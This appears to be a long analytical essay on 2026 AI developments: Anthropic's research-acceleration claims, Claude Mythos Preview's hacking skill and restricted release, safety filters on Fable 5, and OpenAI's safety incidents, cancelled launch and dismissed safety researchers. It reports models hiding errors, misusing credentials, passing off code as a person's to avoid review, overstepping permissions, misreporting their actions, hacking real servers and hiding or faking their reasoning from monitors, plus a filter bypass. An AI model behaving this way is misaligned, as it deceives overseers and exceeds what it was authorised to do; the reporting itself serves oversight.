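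They may also disagree about how strictly computing power limits research. Suppose that testing an idea takes two days of a researcher's time followed by three days of computing. If AI makes the researcher four times as fast, the total falls from five days to 3.5, a speed-up of 1.43. The computing would still take three days however fast the researcher became, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.67, and even a 40-fold gain in productivity would not double the pace.

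In practice, researchers with more time to think can design smaller experiments, drop weak ideas earlier and make programs run more efficiently. The formula allows for this by letting extra labour partly make up for limited computing power. Redwood Research thinks this is closer to the truth than treating computing power as a hard limit, but it warns that the formula may fail for gains above about 30-fold, so the formula's predictions for a 40-fold gain are less reliable than those for a fourfold gain.

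Anthropic did not publish the estimates behind its claim, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is correct. Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic either write up the model behind its estimates, even informally, or let a third party review it in private. This seems reasonable, because Anthropic used that model to judge whether it was close to one of its own safety thresholds.

### The measures Anthropic used next

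In its review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied most on staff's everyday experience. When it reviewed Opus 4.7 the same month, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the capability index showed no sustained doubling in the rate of improvement and the model seemed far from replacing researchers. It did not survey staff about Opus 4.7, because the model was weaker than Mythos Preview.

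In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz noted that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the index's trend line, and took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had been above the line because it was larger. Model size would be another cause unrelated to AI doing research, though different from the human advances Anthropic had described. But a model weaker than its predecessor provides little evidence about whether the best models are improving faster. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) released in May and also judged no more capable than Mythos Preview.

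Claude Mythos 5, released in June with its public version, Fable 5, was a better test. It was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, and staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than three months by then. Anthropic found Mythos 5 on the expected trend line and well below the ability of the company's human engineers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with this. If Mythos Preview had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, Mythos 5 might have been well above the trend. The result counts against a rapid feedback loop in which each model greatly speeds up work on the next, but three months is short, and much of the work on Mythos 5 may have begun before Mythos Preview was available.

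Anthropic also changed the evidence it presented in the Mythos 5 card, which has a section on internal measures of research acceleration, alongside the capability index, but no separate section for a staff survey. The card describes four successful uses by staff, such as strengthening a set of automated tests from a single prompt, and five failures. In one failure, the model tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. Showing successes as well as failures gives a fairer picture than the earlier cards did.

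Anthropic was also concerned about how much the model could help other companies. It added filters to Fable 5 that detect attempts to use it for frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Two days after the launch, it changed the safeguard so that an Opus model handled these requests instead. The company can believe a model is far from replacing its own engineers and still worry that it would speed up a competitor with weaker safety measures.

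Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, added little evidence about the fastest rate of progress because Anthropic considered it no more capable overall than Fable 5.

Another possible measure is the amount of code that staff merge. Kwa argued that the eightfold rise Anthropic reported for the second quarter implies that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. If we treat a doubling as the serial labour gain, Redwood Research's middle estimate puts overall progress at about 1.3 times the old pace. That is faster than Redwood's guess for Mythos Preview would imply, but far from a doubling. The calculation depends on Kwa's assumption about code quality, but not on staff's opinions of their own productivity.

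In August, Anthropic reported signs that its models' ability in automated research was accelerating. This does not mean that AI progress had doubled in speed, because a model can get better at research tasks faster than it speeds up the whole company. In that month's Risk Report, Anthropic also said it was less certain about its models' conduct, after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and it repeated this in September in the system card for Fable 5.1. Those incidents concern the models' behavior, so they do not help measure research acceleration.

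## Claude Mythos Preview: a hacking ability most outsiders could not test

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. Only Anthropic's staff, some 50 partner organisations and a few outside testers could use the model, so most outsiders could not test that skill and had to decide whether to believe those who could. Outsiders also could not check the research gains that staff reported with the model. By contrast, millions of people used ChatGPT and GPT-4o, and they soon showed OpenAI what it had misjudged.

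Many people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Later evidence supported the company's claim that the model was far better than earlier ones at turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or input that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. In the weeks before the April 2026 announcement, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model also wrote working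 exploits for many of the zero-days, with little human help.

These skills can help defenders fix software or attackers break into it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and thought some might be less careful, so it decided to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how access worked. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block them, because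 blocking would also have stopped legitimate defensive work.

The company planned to eventually offer models of this class to everyone, after developing safeguards and trying them first on a less dangerous Opus model.

### The evidence in April

In the system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench hacking tasks it was tested on, in all ten attempts, so that benchmark could no longer measure improvement. CyberGym was more informative. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model reads a general description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a revised score of 0.74 for Opus 4.6, from a later system card, which reduces the gap from 16 points to nine.

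Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of the Firefox browser, and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Mythos Preview tried each group five times and succeeded in roughly 70% of the 250 attempts. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

Almost every success used the same two bugs, which Mythos Preview picked out whichever crash it started from, so the result does not mean that it could exploit 70% of the flaws it was given. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the model produced a full exploit in only about 4% of attempts. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and Mozilla had already fixed the bugs, so the result is a poor guide to the risk for someone using an up-to-date browser. It is still good evidence that the model could recognise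 the most promising flaw and exploit it reliably.

Anthropic also gave an early version to outside partners it did not name. One had built private cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks with planted weaknesses. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one, a task that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. It failed on another range, which imitated industrial equipment, and it could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

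### The sceptics' case

One objection was that Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound dangerous. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that critics accused the company of fearmongering. A restricted release makes this suspicion hard to dispel, because the company gets publicity while customers can't compare the model with its description. But Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, and it disclosed the failures and the weakness of the Firefox result. Its commercial motive is a good reason to want outside checks, but doesn't establish whether the claims were false.

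Critics also had few findings to check. Anthropic could not safely describe unfixed flaws, so for many of them it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document about the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company has not changed the text since April. Until then, readers cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even real.

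The objection that attracted the most attention came from AISLE, a security startup, which reported that small, cheap models with downloadable weights could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. AISLE argued that a defender could do most of the searching by running many adequate models over all the code, without needing one brilliant model. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport all cited this work.

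The same essay points out that AISLE had given the models a lot of help, including which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview had found the flaws without that help. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the small models correctly reported a flaw in all 18 cases where there was one, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 cases where there was none.

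That error rate would make a broad search very laborious. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model with these rates would flag all ten, along with about 6,660 sound sections, so a person would have to check about 667 reports for each real flaw. The true error rate is uncertain because the test had only 36 cases. A second round of automated checks might also remove many of the false reports. AISLE had shown that small models could recognise a flaw once someone pointed them to it, which is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

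### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in April. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete a year earlier. The model was also the first to take over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI may have been the unnamed partner in Anthropic's system card, so it is safer not to count the two accounts as separate evidence.

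AISI warned that its test networks were easier targets than most real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access to them. They did not show whether it could attack a well-defended company.

Then OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Sceptics reasonably asked why Anthropic had withheld a model when the public could use one just as good. The comparison was accurate for the early version of Mythos Preview that was tested, but Anthropic's partners had a stronger one.

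The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. But the newer version also completed AISI's simulated industrial network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

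Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well models develop exploits. It estimated that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, which hid much of the difference.

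The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 3.6 times the 2025 level. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had found 75 bugs, compared with its usual five to ten a month. But the company had used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and the partners together had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

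Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was not serious. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This is only one project, and its code had been checked unusually well, but the result suggests that older tools could already find most of what Mythos Preview could.

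Anthropic's later tests fit the same pattern. In June, it compared Mythos Preview with its successor, Mythos 5, and with Claude Opus 4.8, the best model it then offered to the public.

| Test | Main skill | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, full exploits | Exploiting known flaws | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, average stages reached out of 16 | Exploiting known flaws | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 |
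| CyberGym | Reproducing described flaws | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash caused by a memory error | Finding flaws without hints | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 was much larger at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outside researchers designed ExploitBench. AISI separately found that Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were similar.

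The two skills are also connected, because a model that can write an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from checking false reports. Epoch AI concluded that this ability, along with better judgement of which flaws were serious, was probably Mythos Preview's main advantage in searching for flaws. The sceptics were therefore partly right about discovery, but any who thought Anthropic had made up the leap in hacking ability were wrong.

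### The public version

On 9 June, Anthropic released the next model of this class to selected partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. A monitoring program reads Fable 5's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block it. After a block, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the filters stricter than necessary so that it could release the model sooner. They covered most questions about biology and chemistry as well as hacking.

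The company said the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that this figure includes requests Anthropic meant to block, so it does not measure how often the filters made mistakes. It is also an average over all users, and a biologist may trigger the filters far more often than someone who writes marketing copy.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then found that much weaker models could identify the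 same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic's defence resembled AISLE's argument in April that a result does not show exceptional ability if weaker models can reproduce it. It may also have the same weakness, because Anthropic's post does not explain how much guidance the weaker models received. If testers had pointed them to the flaws, the comparison would show less. The exploit demonstration is stronger evidence, because the task was to exploit a flaw that Fable 5 had already identified.

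### Measuring a model with its safeguards on

Public access to Fable 5 did not let outsiders check Anthropic's claims about hacking. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic did not publish hacking scores for Fable 5, because they would have been nearly the same as Opus 4.8's.

The filters also affected ordinary benchmarks, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators responded. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks, and the evaluator accepted its answers. Vals AI published one score that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its private reasoning test, because Anthropic had begun keeping all prompts to these models for 30 days and the foundation did not want to hand over its questions.

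The difference between the two methods can be written as a formula. If Opus 4.8 takes over on a share *f* of the questions, then:

Score with fallback = (1 − *f*) × *F* + *f* × *O*

Score with refusals as failures = (1 − *f*) × *F*

Here *F* is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answers, and *O* is Opus 4.8's accuracy on the rest. Subtracting the second score from the first gives *f* × *O*, the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in place of Fable 5.

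On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when it included Opus 4.8's answers and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions, or about two in five of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Counting refusals as failures also moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, where few questions triggered the filters, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

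Neither method measures the underlying model's full ability. The score with fallback is a fair guide to what a customer will get if their work resembles the test and their software has fallback switched on. The other score is a better guide for someone whose software receives a refusal instead. To learn about Fable 5 itself, evaluators can limit the comparison to tasks it completed without fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. But this comparison leaves out most of the science and security work that worried Anthropic.

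Users therefore can't conclude from a weak answer about computer security that Mythos 5 is weak at it, or from a good science score that Fable 5 produced the answers. Scores also go out of date when Anthropic changes the filters, even if the model stays the same. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users thought Fable 5 had got worse within days of its return in July. Anthropic had warned that the new filter would flag more harmless coding requests, so some of these users may have been getting Opus 4.8 more often. They could have checked by counting the notices that appear when the models switch.

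### The value of a head start

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated, other developers would probably have reached its level by about November 2026, so the restriction could give defenders a lead of roughly seven months. Defenders kept much of this lead after June, because Fable 5 gave the public most of the model's other abilities but not its hacking skill. Anthropic continued the arrangement in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports.

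A head start protects people only if someone fixes the flaws. Winsome Marketing, citing The Hacker News, says more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws were reported through Project Glasswing, of which 1,094 had been confirmed as that serious. The rest may be real but not yet checked. Microsoft warned that AI tools would put more pressure on the people who sort and repair flaws. If those people were already overloaded, adding staff to the affected projects would have helped more than a longer restriction.

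GPT-5.5's public release did not cause an obvious disaster. This is weak evidence that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview more widely, because GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at writing exploits and successful attacks can take months to discover. Anthropic also had to decide in early April, before anyone could see what happened with GPT-5.5. Given what its staff had found, a temporary restriction was reasonable.

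But it ruled out the months of public use that had reassured METR about Opus 4.6. Glasswing partners were a poor substitute. Anthropic chose them and paid for much of their use, and those that sell security products may benefit when customers worry about attacks. They also had more reason to publicise a dramatic discovery than a search that found nothing. Public access to Fable 5, by contrast, led to a report of a flaw in its safeguards within three days, although the researchers worked for Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner.

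Anthropic could have supplied some of the missing evidence without releasing the model. The dispute over discovery persisted because nobody had published a fair comparison between Mythos Preview and an older model. An independent group could have given both models the same code, budget and software tools, then counted the real flaws and false reports from each. It could have published the totals without describing any unfixed flaws.

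In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply to the program for one of three levels of access to the company's strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of their requests blocked. Many more specialists can now test Anthropic's claims, though the company still decides who qualifies.

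## OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026: disagreement over unreleased models

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders had to rely on what people with access told them. By the autumn, people with access to the strongest unreleased models disagreed among themselves. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

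The charge looks too simple, because leaders at both companies had publicly asked for slower development and OpenAI cancelled a launch over problems its researchers had found. Executives may still have underestimated the risks, or understood them and put money first. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the companies' records.

### Problems that staff find first

A developer's staff use a model for real work before its launch, so they often find problems before outsiders can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company began small-scale internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-launch tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that examines a whole series of actions, then restored limited access.

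OpenAI explained that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Testers who give the model only short tasks will probably miss problems that colleagues soon find when they leave it running overnight.

Staff do not always want more caution than their managers. The OpenAI employee roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, called the model "a well loved system" and took its withdrawal as a good sign for safety, because the company had accepted slower internal work. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had withdrawn it but worried that this counted as good news at all. He also warned that patching one problem at a time leaves a developer exposed to a serious failure later.

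### OpenAI's September

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also considered Astra its best-aligned model so far. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within what the user had authorised.

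Thirteen days later, OpenAI disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation. One model tried to upload files it had written itself so that it could cite them as sources (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI*). Six selected cases cannot show how often models behaved this way. OpenAI also announced how it would report future incidents, and it was introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

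The following week, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed further cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI promised not to resume training until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

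On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had or had not taken. She said it also went ahead without asking permission more often, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

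Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because users often rely on the model's own report of what it did. If an older model oversteps its permission in 1% of tasks and reports it nine times out of ten, users will be unaware of an unauthorised action in one task per 1,000. If a newer model oversteps in 2% of tasks and reports it seven times out of ten, that figure rises sixfold, to six per 1,000, although overstepping has only doubled.

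Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence probably helped the model complete long tasks but made it less likely to stop and ask. In this case the researchers and the company agreed the model was more capable, and the launch failed because of the model's behaviour.

Beaumont describes a delay to the model's release, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. Zeff writes that the company would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. By November, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation did not delay OpenAI's products for long.

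After its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour, even without numerical evidence. It blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour, but the model had done poorly on OpenAI's alignment tests, so the case didn't test the harder part of the promise, which was to act without numerical evidence. Reviewers of GPT-4o, by contrast, had to choose between good scores and a tester's unease.

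Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such choices, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place, so a later model's better score on the same tests would not prove that OpenAI had fixed it.

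### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third member of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang.

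OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Each had a different account of what had happened:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his response: "Talking to METR was my job."
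- Wang said that the reason OpenAI gave her was her access to an executive's email. The company had granted this access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

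The researchers also denied leaking information for an article about Astra's design, and said nobody at OpenAI had asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

OpenAI rejected this account the next day. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust, beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR.

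Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. They can't yet check OpenAI's claim, though the company may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. The researchers give more detail, but they are defending their own conduct. In their letter, they acknowledge that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Korbak could therefore have acted in good faith and still done something that the company considered a violation.

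The dispute also does not show that executives misjudged a model. The three had worked on monitoring and investigation, and neither side says they were dismissed for rating a model's abilities higher than their managers did. The dismissals matter more for their possible effect on other employees. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, staff who do not know them may become more careful about what they say to METR.

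### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

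Outsiders had already seen some of this capability when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. But the sources worried most about monitoring. Researchers have often checked a model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy human monitors.

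Some employees believed the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of what a release would mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic cited a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. Neither spokesperson addressed how well executives understand the models.

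### Are executives out of touch?

The number of sources is weak evidence of how common these views are. If the two companies together had 2,000 technical staff, 25 sources would be just over 1% of them, and a reporter could find that many whether 5% or 60% of staff held these views. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Mills does not say how many sources made the charge about executives, what jobs they had or which executives they meant.

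Employees had good reason to remain anonymous, particularly after the October dismissals, so their anonymity does not make the charge false. There is also some evidence of wider concern, as Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition in favour of pacing AI development. But employees can want a slower pace without believing their executives are ignorant of the risks.

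Executives had said some of the same things in public. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI reported the same day that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, attributes Pachocki's view to the whole company by mid-September. Altman also called for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research quoted an essay by Amodei, the chief executive, to warn that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

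OpenAI's leaders also did not underrate what their models could do. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman called the model a generational leap and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. In 2022, by contrast, he had mistakenly expected little of ChatGPT. But the employees' charge concerned the severity of the risks, not the models' abilities. An executive can think highly of a model's abilities and still know little about how often it lies to users or evades monitors.

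Public statements are easy to make, and a company that asks the whole industry to slow down may mainly want its rivals to do so. OpenAI's decisions to pause training and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence because they required the company to give something up, but they also have other possible explanations. The cancellation became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure over misuse of their models. And managers who act when researchers bring them bad results may still depend on those researchers to notice problems.

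Senior managers probably receive more information than most employees. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimates that a technical job at an AI company closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows. The company keeps the rest from most of its staff. But a chief executive who has read a summary of every test may never have watched a model conceal a mistake, and so could know more than most employees about the company's models overall but less about what it is like to supervise a model.

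Close contact with models can distort employees' judgement too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a manager who uses AI mainly for searches and emails with an Anthropic data scientist who watches models improve all day, then discusses their dangers with like-minded people in the evenings. The data scientist has much better evidence about what models can do, but may hear few counterarguments. Staff had exaggerated some of Mythos Preview's research contributions in its first weeks of use. The sources who had seen containment tests deserve more weight, since those tests bear directly on the risk.

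Money could explain a risky decision just as well as ignorance could. Both companies need revenue to pay for computing power, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. An executive might understand that a model is dangerous and release it anyway because a competitor is about to launch a similar one. Some executives may believe that the danger is smaller than their staff think, or that falling behind a less careful company would be worse.

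### Records that could settle the question

These explanations would leave different traces inside a company.

| Possible explanation | What internal records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Executives did not know how serious the problems were | They hardly used the model before sign-off, and the summaries they read left out the worst findings |
| They knew, but put money or competition first | They read the warnings, then discussed mainly revenue, rivals and launch dates |
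| They knew, but thought the risk was smaller | They wrote down reasons and estimates that someone could later check |
| Employees overestimated the risk | Most of the specific failures that employees predicted did not happen |

The company could begin by listing who used the model before sign-off, for how long and on what tasks. Hours alone would not be enough, because an executive who spent ten hours having the model edit speeches or draft emails would still be a light user, and might understand the danger less well than one who spent two hours with researchers reading records of its worst failures. The company should also keep successive drafts of its safety summary, which would show whether testers' warnings became weaker before they reached senior executives.

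It could then test whether working with a model changes executives' minds. Before a release review, each executive would estimate the chance that the model takes a serious unauthorised action in its first month of use. They would then spend two days working with the model alongside the researchers who had tested it, and estimate again. If their typical estimate rose from 2% to 20%, they had been out of touch. If it started close to the researchers' estimate and they approved the launch anyway, ignorance of the risk could not explain the decision, and the minutes of the meeting would become more important for understanding it.

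One launch could not show whether 2% or 20% was the better estimate, since under either estimate the action would probably not happen. The company would need estimates for many models and several kinds of failure to learn whether executives or researchers were better calibrated.

### Oversight before outsiders can test

Public use revealed how sycophantic GPT-4o was and reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6. It cannot provide such evidence about a model that only the developer's staff can use, although the model can still misuse credentials or leave its test environment.

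Shlegeris guesses that inside access is about as useful as knowing what outsiders will learn over the next 2.5 months, an estimate that several AI company employees shared. The gap has sometimes been much longer, as with GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company kept secret for about ten months. Shlegeris expects competition to shorten the gap at first, but thinks it could grow again if a leading company keeps its best models to speed up its own research. If Anthropic and OpenAI reserve future models for internal use, outsiders may never be able to test some of them directly.

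Companies also often use weaker safeguards internally. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, warned that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and may run without internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic acknowledged that when its models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing our model development* that it was applying safeguards earlier in training and to more of its internal testing.

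Until outsiders can use a model, the main checks are employees who object, records of what the model has done, and outside evaluators the company has given access.

Employees can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model, but to report it they need to know whom they can tell and what they may share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with external safety organisations. This seems sensible whichever side is right about the dismissals, because clear rules would protect both confidential information and the people who handle it. OpenAI's new internal reporting process may help, but employees will judge it partly by what happens to the first people who use it to object to a launch.

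Logs record what a model did even if nobody dares to report it, but someone has to read them. Anthropic had records of its models breaking into real websites but overlooked them until it did a large review. People cannot read millions of agent sessions, so companies use AI to search them. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used after one recent incident "super, super unreliable". If models increasingly hide their reasoning, logs of their written reasoning will be less informative than logs of their commands, file changes and network traffic. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor.

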